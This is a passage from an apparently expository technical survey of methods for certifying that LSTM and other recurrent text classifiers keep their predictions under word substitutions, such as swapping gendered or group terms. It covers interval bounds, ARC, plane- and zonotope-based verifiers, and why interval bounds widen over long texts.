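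A better choice of axes removes much of this excess. If one word is at (0, 0) and the other is at (3, 4), the smallest box containing both is a 3 by 4 rectangle, which includes the point (3, 0), far from both words. Rotating the axes so that one runs from word to word changes the vectors to (0, 0) and (5, 0). The box is then the line segment between them, which contains only weighted averages of the two vectors. Such a rotation exists for any pair of words, such as "she" and "he". Six unrelated terms can differ in five independent directions, and no rotation makes their box fit as tightly.

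Jia and colleagues let the network find suitable axes itself. Their classifiers pass each pre-trained vector through an extra layer before IBP draws the box:

```
φ(w) = ReLU(A · pretrained(w) + b)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and A and b are learned during training. The layer must be applied to the GloVe vectors before the box is drawn around them, because drawing the box first and then sending it through the layer preserves all the empty space. With the box drawn first, or with no layer at all, the best certified accuracy a convolutional network reached on the development data was 52.2%, about 20 points below the usual design.

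### A loss that includes the worst case

An ordinary LSTM has no reason to keep its intervals narrow, and IBP certified none of the film reviews for the one that Jia and colleagues trained in the usual way. They therefore put the bound into the training itself. For each text, the loss to be minimised is

```
(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · worst-case loss
```

The worst-case loss is the loss at the least favourable end of the score's range, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. In the small-network example above, the correct label is "harmless". The original sentence has a toxicity probability of 0.27 and an ordinary loss of 0.32. The upper end of the IBP range corresponds to a probability of 0.68 and a loss of 1.14. With κ = 0.8, which Jia's group used for film reviews, the total loss is 0.98, of which 0.91 comes from the worst-case term.

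The interval rules consist of additions, multiplications and increasing functions, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to every weight. Training can lower this loss by shrinking the weights along the directions in which the listed words differ, which reduces the radius of every weighted sum. It can also push gates towards 0 or 1, where σ is nearly flat and narrows the intervals passing through it. For example, σ maps the interval from 3 to 6 to one from 0.95 to 1.00. Smaller recurrent weights also help. Changing the weight of −2 in the small network to −0.5 reduces the IBP width after "boss" from 2.61 to 1.27, although the text is still not certified.

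Training thus finds a network on which IBP is accurate, without improving IBP itself. That network may have lower clean accuracy. One pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

Starting with the full boxes can go badly, because a fresh network produces ranges too wide to be informative. The usual remedy is to begin with ordinary training and to phase in the worst case. A factor ε shrinks each box towards the original word's vector:

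```
l_j ← φ(x)_j − ε (φ(x)_j − l_j)
u_j ← φ(x)_j + ε (u_j − φ(x)_j)
```

The box grows from a point at ε = 0 to its full size at ε = 1. For the LSTM, Jia and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 1 and κ from 0 to 0.8 over twenty passes through the data, then continued training with both at their final values. Huang and colleagues also shifted the weights gradually, until the worst case made up three quarters of the loss.

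Jia's group tested the schedule on 1,000 development reviews. The LSTM reached 62.5% certified accuracy when the box size and κ both rose slowly, but only 43.7% when the boxes had their full size from the start while κ rose. They conclude that growing the boxes slowly is important. Their other two runs slightly qualify that conclusion, at least for the LSTM. With κ at its final value throughout, it reached 63.0% when the boxes grew and 62.0% when they did not. Accuracy dropped sharply only when full-size boxes were combined with a small initial κ, the weight on the worst case, and the paper does not explain why.

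Worst-case training made the boxes smaller. Jia et al. measured the average side length of the box around each word and its synonyms, in standard deviations, before and after the extra word layer. In a convolutional network with worst-case training, the layer shrank the box for 78.2% of the words that had synonyms. In the same network with ordinary training, it did so for 54.5%, not much better than chance.

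For protected attributes, the layer could go further and give all the listed words nearly the same vector, which would amount to a learned version of the placeholder filter. This would not work for synonyms. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its synonyms, the synonyms of those synonyms and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that merged them could no longer tell a good review from a bad one. Lists of protected-attribute words don't chain in this way, because swapping "he" and "she" never leads to an unrelated word like "terrible". Attribute words may therefore be harder than synonyms for an ordinarily trained network, but easier for one trained with the bound.

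In a small experiment, an LSTM read sequences of three to ten words and had to report whether the first and last were the same. Every word in between could change into any other word in the vocabulary, so the interval box for each was as large as possible. After worst-case training, interval bound propagation (IBP) certified the correct answer for all 1,000 test sequences. Large distances between word vectors therefore do not rule out a certificate on their own if the task can do without the words that change. But the sequences were short and artificial, and the network got stuck in poor solutions unless it first had fifty passes of ordinary training. In hate speech detection, the group words do help to predict the label, so the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss conflict.

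Worst-case training also rewards a network for relying on words that cannot change. Jia and colleagues anticipated this and deleted from the reviews every word outside the counter-fitted vocabulary. Those words had no permitted synonyms, so a classifier could have earned certificates by basing its predictions on them. The same fix would not work for fairness, where the substitution set covers only a few dozen terms and deleting all other words would remove nearly all the text. The training is meant to shift the evidence from "gay" to the rest of the comment, but the rest includes words that merely tend to accompany "gay", and the loss does not penalize relying on those any more than on other fixed words.

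The set of substitutions used in training can differ from the set the certificate covers. Jia's group trained against all eight neighbours of a word but certified only against those that a language model scored as plausible in the sentence. One could likewise train a fairness classifier on every listed term and leave the asymmetric cases, such as "That's so gay", out of the certificate.

### Sharing states between versions with ARC

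IBP as described so far lets every position vary at once and puts all the resulting versions of the text into one box. Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC) puts some of these versions in separate boxes. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) designed it for recurrent networks in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. They tested it on synonyms, deleted stop words and duplicated words but, again, not on substitutions of protected-attribute words.

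The user describes the permitted changes in a small language of string transformations. Each transformation T has a match function, which picks out the stretches of text it applies to, and a replace function, which lists what may stand there instead. A limit δ gives the number of times the transformation may occur in one text. The whole substitution set is then a short list:

```
S = {(T_1, δ_1), ..., (T_n, δ_n)}
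```

The changes cannot overlap. In the paper's running example, one transformation deletes "to" or "the" and another replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies", and each can be applied at most once.

The replacement can be longer or shorter than the original, which matters because names of groups vary in length. Replacing "white" with "African American" shifts every later word by one position. ARC's language can express this change, but the position-by-position sets of Jia and colleagues cannot. ARC's language can also insert a group word, as when "a woman" becomes "a Muslim woman".

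ARC exploits the states that versions with the same beginning share, as "She hates her boss" and "She hates his boss" do up to "hates". For substitutions of single words, let B(k, j) be a box that contains every state the network can be in after j words, exactly k of them replaced. There are two ways to get there. Either word j is the original one and the k replacements came earlier, or word j is itself a replacement and k − 1 came earlier:

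```
B(k, j) = smallest box containing both
            LSTM( original word j,            B(k, j−1) )
            LSTM( box of its replacements,    B(k−1, j−1) )
```

B(0, 0) is the starting state, with all entries zero. The step marked LSTM uses the interval rules of Jia's group. Merging the two results loses precision, as it does whenever two intervals are far apart. For example, the smallest interval containing both [1, 2] and [10, 12] is [1, 12], most of which is in neither.

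For the example, the boxes after three words hold these beginnings:

| Replacements so far | Texts in the box |
|---|---|
| 0 | She hates her |
| 1 | He hates her; She hates his |
| 2 | He hates his |

In the small network, two of the three boxes are single points. The box for one replacement runs from −0.22 to 0.20, where plain IBP had −0.67 to 0.82. After "boss" it runs from −0.38 to 0.51, and the highest score over all three boxes is −0.07. That is below the threshold, so ARC certifies all four versions of a sentence that plain IBP could not certify. The margin is thin, given that the true maximum is −0.84, but the proof is complete. ARC uses at most three boxes per word, while plain IBP uses one.

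For transformations that change the length, ARC has to track two positions, the number i of words in the altered text and the number j of original words used up. If T_k replaces s_k words with t_k words, the second line of the recursion reaches back to the box at (i − t_k, j − s_k) with one use of T_k fewer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the final boxes contain every state that a permitted text can produce, so the method is sound. They also show that the number of LSTM steps grows in proportion to

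```
L · n · δ_1 · δ_2 · ... · δ_n
```

where L is the length of the text. The size of the word lists doesn't appear, because each list enters as one box. An earlier method by Xu and colleagues (2020) is the special case with substitutions only.

Limiting the number of substitutions can make a large set of texts manageable. A text with four names, each drawn from a list of fifty, has 6,250,000 versions, but only 14,603 of them change at most two names. If the text is 100 words long, ARC covers those 14,603 versions with at most 600 interval steps. For synonym substitutions, Zhang's group certified a whole test set of short film reviews in 3.6 minutes on average, with up to about 10^10 versions per sentence.

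A limit on the number of replaced words makes sense for synonyms, because changing two words is harder to notice than changing twenty, but it suits protected attributes less well. In a biography with twenty gendered words, a consistent swap changes all twenty, so a limit of two would exclude it and cover 210 mixed versions instead. Raising the limit to twenty would include the consistent swap, but also every mixture. ARC counts replacements without recording which ones it made, so it cannot enforce consistency. For a consistent swap, running the classifier once on each of the two versions remains the simpler proof.

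Huang and colleagues limited the number of substitutions in another way, by changing the shape of the input. A box around the whole sentence would allow all its words to change at once. They drew instead the smallest convex shape around the original sentence and every version with a single substitution, and enlarged it by the factor δ:

```
corner m = original + δ · (version m − original)
```

This shape contains every text with up to δ substitutions. It works because the first layer of their convolutional network takes in the whole sentence, so they can compute the layer's exact range from the corners before switching to intervals. An LSTM has no such layer. The enlargement also has a drawback that grows with the distance between words. With δ = 2, the corner for replacing "she" with "he" lies as far beyond "he" as "he" lies from "she", where there may be no word.

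### Networks that read in two directions or along a tree

Zhang and colleagues handle the backward half of a bidirectional LSTM by reversing the text and every transformation, then running the same recursion. Within each transformation, they reverse the word order of both the match and the replacement, so "African American" becomes "American African" in either one.

The recursion stores only states at which a transformation is complete, which is not enough for classifiers that average the hidden states of all positions, such as that of Jia and colleagues. If "African American" replaces "white", the state after "African" enters the average, but the boxes described above leave it out, so a proof based on them alone would be unsound. ARC therefore uses a second set of boxes that includes these intermediate states, which multiplies the number of steps by the length of the longest replacement.

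A tree LSTM follows the grammatical structure of the sentence. It starts with single words and combines neighbouring parts in pairs until one state represents the whole sentence. The permitted changes have to be divided between the branches. If a phrase contains exactly two replacements, both may be in its left part, both in its right part, or one in each. ARC computes the combined state for every division and draws a box around the results. The amount of computation now depends on the square of the product of the limits. Deleting a word also alters the tree, since the neighbouring part moves up to replace the phrase the two formed.

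Even with these refinements, the bounds are of little use on a network that wasn't trained with them. ARC could certify fewer than 5% of the test sentences for a plain LSTM trained without the bounds. After Zhang and colleagues added ARC's bounds to the training loss, phasing them in as Jia's group had done, ARC certified more than half.

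## Tighter bounds: planes, zonotopes and limits on derivatives

For an ordinarily trained LSTM, interval bounds certify almost no texts, partly because they ignore that a gate and a candidate depend on the same word. Later methods account for some of this dependence and can certify texts for which interval bounds are too loose.

The product σ(v) · tanh(y) causes most of the difficulty in bounding an LSTM. The network computes it twice at every step, when the input gate scales the candidate and when the output gate scales the cell state. The product is a twisted surface over v and y, so no plane can match it exactly. The forget gate adds a similar product, σ(v) · z, where z is the old cell state.

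Most of the experiments tested small changes to word vectors, pixels or sound signals. A few tested synonym substitution, and none tested protected attributes. The mathematics also applies to words such as "she" and "he", because it requires only a range of vectors for each word. The reported percentages, however, can't be assumed to apply to those words.

### Two planes around a curved surface

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, enclose the surface between two planes:

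```
a v + b y + c  ≤  σ(v) · tanh(y)  ≤  A v + B y + C
```

The planes only have to hold for the values that v and y can take at that step. Two horizontal planes, at the lowest and highest points of the surface, are always valid and give the same result as the interval rule. Tilted planes also reflect how the product changes with v and y. Ko and colleagues search for good tilts by gradient descent.

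In the invented one-cell network that reads "She hates her boss", the first word has a value x between 0 ("she") and 1 ("he"). Its gate input is v = 0.85x and its candidate input is y = 0.42 − 0.62x. One valid pair of planes is

```
−0.047v + 0.479y − 0.004  ≤  σ(v) · tanh(y)  ≤  0.094v + 0.479y + 0.003
```

Inserting the formulas for v and y leaves bounds in x alone:

```
0.197 − 0.337x  ≤  σ(v) · tanh(y)  ≤  0.204 − 0.217x
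```

The product therefore lies between −0.14 and 0.20, which is almost exactly its true range. The interval rule gave an upper limit of 0.28.

To bound the score of a whole text, the method starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the last product with a plane, using the upper plane where the product has a positive weight in the score and the lower plane where the weight is negative. The result is a linear expression in the previous state, which contains further products, and the method replaces those in the same way. At the end only the word vectors remain:

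```
score  ≤  w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2 + ... + w_T · x_T + constant
```

If each vector may move by up to ε from its original value, the highest value of this expression is its value at the original vectors plus, for each word, ε times the size of w_t, measured in the dual of the norm used for ε. Ko and colleagues repeat the calculation with different values of ε to find the largest one they can certify.

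The table compares the cell state's range in the invented network under each method.

| Word read | True range of c | Interval range | Range from planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| she / he | −0.14 to 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.28 | −0.14 to 0.20 |
| hates | 0.11 to 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.56 | 0.11 to 0.41 |
| her / his | −0.22 to 0.20 | −0.67 to 0.82 | −0.27 to 0.25 |
| boss | 0.00 to 0.08 | −1.23 to 1.38 | −0.02 to 0.12 |

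The planes make the largest difference at the last word. The old state enters the new one through the forget gate with a weight of 0.9. It also lowers the new content, which the upper plane represents with a weight of about −0.83. These weights sum to only 0.07, so most of the uncertainty about the old state cancels. The intervals don't capture this cancellation. The planes give an upper bound of −0.76 on the score, close to the true maximum of −0.84 and far below the threshold of 0, so all four versions of the sentence are certified. Real LSTMs have dozens or hundreds of cells that influence one another, and the planes fit them less well.

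Ko and colleagues tested twelve networks on images of handwritten digits, feeding in each image as a sequence of horizontal slices, like words in a sentence. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units and four slices, the average certified radius was 0.0202, meaning that every pixel could change by up to that much without changing the label. The best attack needed a change of 0.2546, about 13 times as large. With 14 slices, the certified radius fell to 0.0099 and the attack needed 0.3148, about 32 times as much. The true limit for each setting lies between the certified radius and the change the attack needed. On 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 images took about four hours with four slices and a day with 14.

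They also applied the method to pen strokes and to an LSTM that sorts English questions by the type of answer expected, changing one stroke or word at a time. In two sample questions, the words "name" and "mountain" were among the three with the smallest certified radius, which fits their importance for the answer type. These examples show which words a network is sensitive to, but not what share of questions would keep their label under a real substitution.

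### Choosing better planes

Gradient descent for every product is slow, and it may stop at a poor plane. Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, instead uses linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Prover picks 100 random points in the permitted rectangle of v and y. Among the planes that lie below the surface at all these points, it then finds the one with the smallest total distance to the surface.

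The plane may still cut through the surface between the sampled points, which would make the method unsound. Ryou and colleagues therefore compute the largest violation exactly and move the plane by that amount. The largest violation can only occur at a corner, at certain points on the edges or at an interior point that solves a fourth-degree equation, so there are few places to check. In the "she"/"he" example, an upper plane through three corners of the surface dips up to 0.006 below the surface and has to move up by that amount.

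The plane with the smallest average distance from the surface may be loose where the network's worst case occurs. Prover therefore computes five candidate planes, one from points in the whole rectangle and four from points in the triangles that its diagonals create, and takes a weighted average of them. Any such average is sound, because an average of planes that lie below the surface also lies below it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of all the averages together to raise the certified lead of the correct label. In Ryou and colleagues' worked example, averaging raised the lower bound on this lead from −0.11 with the best single planes to 0.01, and the bound must be positive to certify the label.

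The comparison used ten digit images, each split into seven slices, and an LSTM with 32 hidden units. For a change to the first slice, the slowest case, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 seconds with averaged planes, and both versions certified larger radii than POPQORN on every slice.

Averaging helps some networks more than others. When every slice could change by 0.01, it raised the share of certified images from 65% to 95% for a three-layer LSTM with four slices, but only from 56% to 63% for a one-layer LSTM with seven slices. These runs took 43 and 32 seconds per image, respectively. The shares include only images that the network originally classified correctly, so they are somewhat higher than certified accuracy would be.

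Ryou and colleagues also tested Prover on speech and motion-sensor data, but not on text. An LSTM with two layers of 50 units recognised 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. Of the recordings this LSTM classified correctly, Prover certified 75% against noise 110 decibels quieter than the speech and 46% against noise 100 decibels quieter. The largest network had four layers of 256 units and classified movements such as walking.

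Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, changed the criterion for a good plane. The two planes and the four sides of the permitted rectangle enclose a block with slanted ends, the truncated prism of the title. Their method, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of the block's height at its centre, which determines its volume, and the slope of its two ends, a proxy for its surface area. After trying many weights, they chose 0.674 for the height.

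They attribute the improvement partly to solving for both planes at once, so that each takes account of the other, but their formula does not support this. Each quantity is the sum of a term for the upper plane and a term for the lower, and no constraint links the planes, so solving for each plane separately would give the same result. The new element is the preference for flatter planes. The height alone adds little, because Prover's average distance approaches the same criterion as the number of sampled points grows.

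Flatter planes certified more. On digit images with a radius of 0.012, four slices and a one-layer LSTM with 32 units, DeepPrism certified 83% with single planes, compared with 45% for Prover. DeepPrism took 1.79 seconds and Prover took 1.47. On speech, the gain in certification was usually three percentage points or less.

DeepPrism also tests short film reviews, shifting each coordinate of every word's GloVe vector by up to the radius. The last column gives results for averages of planes, with the rectangle divided into 16 smaller rectangles.

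| Radius | Prover, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, averaged planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.07 | 48% | 59% | 88% |
| 0.09 | 27% | 28% | 69% |
| 0.11 | 11% | 16% | 54% |
| 0.13 | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 2% | 4% |

At medium radii, averaging over many planes matters more than the criterion for choosing each one. It also takes about ten times as long (223 to 294 seconds instead of roughly 23). Lin and colleagues also compare against RNN-Guard, but the first five of its six accuracy figures for film reviews are identical to its five figures for spoken digits. One of the two columns is probably a copying error, so the comparison with Prover is more reliable.

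### Zonotopes and changes to every word

A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. If the unknown e represents the choice between "she" and "he", the first word's value is x = 0.5 + 0.5e, and its candidate input is y = 0.11 − 0.31e. Any later quantity that depends on the same word contains the same e. When the network adds two such quantities, the coefficients of e add, so opposite effects cancel.

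Weighted sums keep this form exactly, but tanh does not. Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, enclose tanh between two parallel lines, and each product of gates between two parallel planes. The result is again a zonotope, with one new unknown to cover the gap between the lines or planes. For the candidate input in the example, the lines have a slope of 0.96, and the candidate becomes

```
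tanh(y)  =  0.105 − 0.297e + 0.006e'
```

Here e' is the new unknown. POPQORN and Prover can use planes with different slopes above and below the surface, while a zonotope needs parallel planes. But the zonotope passes through the network only once, from the first word to the last, without substitution back to the input.

Du and colleagues worked out formulas for the planes case by case, which avoids POPQORN's gradient descent. For a small plain recurrent network that reads pen strokes, their certified radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's. They also tested networks with 32 hidden units on film reviews, malicious web addresses and toxic comments. Of these tasks, protected attributes matter most for toxic comments, but the test shifted word vectors instead of substituting words. The slides for their conference talk list word substitution as a possible extension.

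Most of these tests changed one word or stroke at a time. A proof that no single change affects the prediction does not rule out an effect from several changes together, such as replacing both "she" and "her" in the same sentence. In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) let every word vector change at once and describe their method as the first certified defence against such changes. This claim is true at most for a narrow class of methods, since interval bounds for synonyms had already let every word change in 2019 and Prover had let every slice change. The Cert-RNN slides also report a test with every step perturbed.

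RNN-Guard's technical contribution is a correction to the zonotope. In the example, the expression for tanh(y) can reach 0.105 + 0.297 + 0.006 = 0.408, although the candidate never exceeds tanh(0.42) = 0.397, because the parallel lines extend beyond the curve at one end. RNN-Guard therefore also computes the plain interval, which takes little computation, and uses the stricter limit each time it needs a numerical range. The tighter range gives tighter lines at the next step.

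This correction raised certified accuracy on film reviews from 6.80% to 14.81% for an LSTM with 32 hidden units, but only from 17.38% to 17.83% for a GRU of the same size. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of non-linear operations in an LSTM. Both versions took about 74 seconds for the whole test set of some 4,800 reviews, far less than the plane-based methods need.

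They then trained networks with the RNN-Guard bound in the loss, as others had done with interval bounds. When each coordinate could move by up to 0.03, the LSTM's certified accuracy on film reviews was 65.29%, compared with 0.41% after ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell only from 75.24% to 73.94%, but training time rose from 9 seconds to almost an hour per pass through the data. On toxic comments, they trained only plain recurrent networks, which reached certified accuracies of 76.41% and 78.48% at a radius of 0.05.

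Other results in the same paper cast doubt on these figures. Zhang and colleagues attacked the trained networks with a tool that automatically tries many combinations of attack methods. Accuracy under attack was 56.80% for the LSTM on film reviews, and 36.56% and 42.96% for the two networks on toxic comments. Accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy if both are measured at the same radius on the same texts, and they describe the settings as consistent. Either the attack exceeded the permitted radius, the test texts differed, or some of the certificates are wrong. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the certified figures for toxic comments are weak evidence.

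### Splitting a range at a chosen step

When planes are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and solve each part separately. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, do this for recurrent networks without gates. They start with POPQORN's bounds and, if these fail, look for units whose input can be either negative or positive, because the straight lines that bound ReLU and tanh fit worst there.

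They split one such range at zero and compute the bounds again for each half. ReLU is linear on each half, so the error at that unit disappears. For tanh, the error only gets smaller. The text gets a certificate if both halves pass. In their example, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 and another label's score is at most 0.21, so the result is inconclusive. After one split, the correct label's score is at least 0.23 in the positive half and 0.27 in the negative half, while the other label's score is at most 0.19 and 0.17 respectively, so the text gets a certificate.

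Each further split can double the number of cases, so Lin and Hong split only the units that they estimate contribute most to the correct label's score. They split these in the order in which the network computes them, because a tighter range at an early step also tightens every later one. On photographs rearranged as sequences and on pen strokes, they verified more inputs than with POPQORN's bounds alone. Running time grew with the length of the sequence and the number of successive splits. They did not test text or LSTMs.

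An LSTM would probably benefit less from splitting at zero, because σ(v) · tanh(y) remains curved on both sides. For attribute substitution, it is more natural to split on the word itself. Treating "she" and "he" as separate cases removes all uncertainty about that word, so the planes only have to cover the remaining positions. Splitting at every position would mean running the network on every version of the text.

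### From a radius to a list of words

Fairness certificates concern words, so a certified radius, which is a distance between vectors, must be related to word substitutions. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. The maximal safe radius of a text is its distance, in the space of word vectors, to the nearest point at which the label changes. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so they compute lower and upper bounds. An adapted version of POPQORN gives the lower bound for recurrent networks, and a search for word substitutions that change the label gives the upper bound. They tested sentiment and news classifiers by substituting plausible alternatives such as synonyms, but did not study protected attributes.

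If a radius r is certified for the word at position t, the label stays the same for every replacement word w with

```
distance between φ(w) and φ(x_t)  ≤  r
```

Checking a particular word therefore only requires comparing the distance between two word vectors with the certified radius. If "he" lies within the certified radius of "she", replacing "she" with "he" cannot change the prediction; if it lies outside, the swap may or may not change it. The distance must use the same norm as the radius. A radius certified for one position at a time covers a single substitution, while a radius certified for all positions together covers any combination of substitutions within it.

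The radii achieved so far look too small to cover word substitutions. Suppose each coordinate of a 50-dimensional embedding varies with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated words then differ by about 3.5 in the coordinate where they are furthest apart, and a certificate that limits each coordinate separately would need a radius of that size. In the film-review tests, almost no certificates remained at a radius of 0.15. The gap is large, although "she" and "he" are surely closer together than two random words, and real embeddings may have a smaller spread.

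A radius also covers much more than the listed words. If one word is at (0, 0) and the other at (3, 4), the smallest box around both has an area of 12. A square centred on the first word must extend by 4 in every direction to reach the second, which gives an area of 64. With hundreds of coordinates, the difference is far larger. Zonotopes and planes can start from the box around the permitted words instead of a radius, as interval bounds do.

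Planes even allow a more precise last step. Because the final bound on the score is linear in each word vector, its maximum over a list is simply the highest value among the listed words:

```
score  ≤  Σ_t  max over permitted words w of  w_t · φ(w)  + constant
```

With six terms at each of five positions, this takes 30 small calculations instead of 7,776 runs of the network. This step excludes combinations of coordinates that belong to no word. They still affect the bounds somewhat, because every pair of planes must be valid over the whole range of its inputs, and distant words make those ranges wide.

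### Limits on how fast the output can change

A bound on the network's derivatives gives a different kind of proof. If the score can rise by at most 2 for each unit that an input moves, then moving the input by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2. The Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), from 2025, collects such limits for every pair of an input and an output. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope itself changes. For one output F, the limits are

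```
M_j   ≥  |∂F/∂x_j|             everywhere in the permitted region
T_jk  ≥  |∂²F/∂x_j ∂x_k|       everywhere in the permitted region
```

If the input moves by d, they prove that

```
|F(x + d) − F(x)|  ≤  Σ_j M_j |d_j|  +  ½ Σ_jk T_jk |d_j| |d_k|
```

The product σ(v) · tanh(y) again serves as an example. Its slope is never more than 0.25 in the direction of v or 1 in the direction of y. Its second derivatives are at most 0.10 for v alone, 0.77 for y alone and 0.25 for the two together. Exchanging "she" for "he" in the invented network moves v by 0.85 and y by −0.62. The inequality then gives

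```
first-order term     0.25 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.62                                  = 0.83
second-order term    ½ (0.10 × 0.85² + 0.77 × 0.62² + 2 × 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.62) = 0.32
limit on the change                                                           = 1.15
```

The true change is 0.34, and even plain intervals limit it to 0.42. Limits on derivatives are loose here because they use the steepest slope everywhere and add the effects of v and y, even though these partly cancel.

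The example also shows a weakness in the inequality itself. M limits the slope at every point between the two inputs, so the first-order term of 0.83 is already a valid bound, and adding the second-order term can only loosen it. If the first term instead used the slope at the original text, where the slopes for "she" are 0.10 and 0.42, the bound would be 0.35 + 0.32 = 0.66, which is tighter than 0.83. But the inequality as Bouri and colleagues state it uses the steepest slope anywhere, so it can never certify a text that GBM's first-order term cannot certify for the same network.

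Any advantage must therefore come from training. Bouri and colleagues add the limits to the loss as penalties:

```
loss  =  classification loss  +  β · (sum of all M)  +  γ · (sum of all T)
```

The penalties push the network towards gentler slopes and less curvature. Training needs no list of synonyms or group words, which makes the method attractive when the final list of substitutions is unknown. However, the penalties also make the network less sensitive to every word, including the ones that should decide the label.

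There are also many second-order limits. Bouri and colleagues derive them for one LSTM cell, whose inputs are the word vector, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state. With 300-dimensional word vectors and 128 hidden units, M has about 71,000 entries and T about 40 million. A proof for a whole text has to connect the limits from one step to the next and needs limits for the cell state, because Bouri and colleagues' formulas cover only the hidden state.

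They tested LSTMs and convolutional networks on synonym substitution and report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than GBM. Their abstract and introduction do not specify what counts as certified. The 90.7% is a lower limit on true worst-case accuracy if the inequality ruled out a label change for every text counted, but only an upper limit if the texts just kept their labels under a particular set of attacks. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 63.0% that Jia and colleagues certified for an LSTM with interval bounds.

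## Why the bounds widen with the length of the text

In the four-word example, the interval range of the cell state grew from 0.42 to 2.61 while the true range shrank to 0.08. Reviews and biographies run to hundreds of words, and this overestimate can compound with each word. Xie and Alanwar trace it to two causes. Within a single step, interval arithmetic may return a box larger than the set of states the update can produce. Across steps, a box may include corners that no text reaches, and the next step carries them forward as if they were real states. They call a shape "exact in time" for a particular recurrence if the second cause never occurs. Their tests used small shifts of word vectors and synonym substitution, not substitution of protected-attribute words, but the theory needs only a range for each word vector.

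### A box around a rotating state

The loss across steps can occur in a network with no gates and no curved functions. One of their examples has a state of two numbers and the update

```
h_t = U h_{t-1} + b x_t

U = 0.6 × [  1  1 ]      b = [ 0.5 ]
          [ -1  1 ]          [ 0.5 ]
```

Each input x_t can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. Multiplying by U rotates the state by 45 degrees and shortens it to 85% of its length, so the effect of each input shrinks toward zero over later steps. The state stays within about 4.7ε of zero however long the sequence is.

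The interval box is a square. Rotating a square by 45 degrees puts its corners on the axes, and the smallest upright square around the result has sides 1.41 times as long. The shortening does not make up for this, because 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2. The box therefore grows by 20% at every step, in addition to the new input, and its radius after t steps is

```
2.5 × (1.2^t − 1) × ε
```

The table compares this radius with the largest value that the first number in the state can really reach, both in multiples of ε.

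| Steps | True limit | Interval limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 12.98 |
| 20 | 2.92 | 93.3 |
| 50 | 3.03 | 22,749 |

Moore described this "wrapping effect" in a 1966 book on interval arithmetic. The effect depends on the enclosing shape as much as on the network. A disk looks the same after a rotation, so enclosing the two numbers in a disk instead of a square keeps the radius at or below 4.7ε at every text length.

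### Shrinking changes and growing intervals

LSTMs and GRUs lose precision in a related way, because a change in the state reaches the next state by several routes. In the invented one-cell network, take a small change in the cell state after "She". Its effect on the cell state after "hates" has three parts:

```
through the forget gate      +0.900
through the input gate       +0.123
through the candidate        −0.444
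true effect                   0.579
sum of the absolute values    1.467
```

The true change shrinks to 58% of its size, but the bound from interval arithmetic grows by 47% because it bounds each route separately and adds up the sizes. In a full LSTM, a matrix of derivatives describes the true effect. A second matrix, built from absolute values along every route, describes the effect on a narrow interval, which can widen even when the true change shrinks.

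Xie and Alanwar measured both rates in two-layer LSTMs and GRUs they had trained on film reviews. For the median review, true changes died away along the text, but the interval map widened narrow intervals by a factor of 1.17 to 2.3 per word (0.16 to 0.84 nats). Even at the lowest rate, 50 words widen a narrow interval by a factor of about 3,000. The growth stops only because tanh confines the hidden state to values between −1 and 1, and by then the interval covers so much of that range that it no longer restricts the label.

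They also prove that an LSTM can contract while its intervals stay wide forever. Their network has two hidden units, with the input and output gates fixed at 0.9997 and the forget gate fixed at 0.0003. The matrix U from the rotation example connects the hidden state to the next candidate. Any two input sequences produce hidden states that differ by at most about 9.3ε, but for every ε above zero the interval converges to a width of at least 0.94, nearly half the full range. In a run of 400 steps with ε = 10^−8, the interval was 0.943 wide, while 2,000 random input sequences produced states less than 4 × 10^−8 apart.

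A smaller input error only delays the widening. The interval reaches half its final width after 14 steps for ε = 0.01, after 39 for ε = 0.0001 and after 90 for ε = 10^−8. Each hundredfold reduction in ε thus delays the widening by about 25 words, and the vectors for "she" and "he" will usually differ by far more than 0.01. The construction shows that this can happen in an LSTM, but it need not happen in a trained one, and the proof does not extend to GRUs.

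Training against the bound kept the intervals narrow in Jia and colleagues' LSTM, but it does not always work. Xie and Alanwar trained LSTMs and GRUs with interval bounds under synonym substitution, on reviews of up to 512 words, and every model ended up assigning the more common label to all reviews.

### How far back a changed word can lie

Changing a single word and varying its distance from the end of the text tests the effect of length directly. Xie and Alanwar put 1,024 words of licence text before each review and let the vector of one word move by up to ε in every coordinate. They searched for the largest ε, down to 10^−12, at which a method could still certify the label. They tested ordinarily trained networks from three training runs, using 200 reviews for each run.

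For LSTMs and GRUs, the median radius that interval bounds could certify was largest for words near the end of the text, and within 16 words it fell to about a ten-thousandth of its value for the second-to-last word. Interval bounds certified nothing for words 128 or more words from the end. They would therefore give no certificate for a biography that mentions "she" only once, 128 words before its end, even if the vector for "he" were almost identical.

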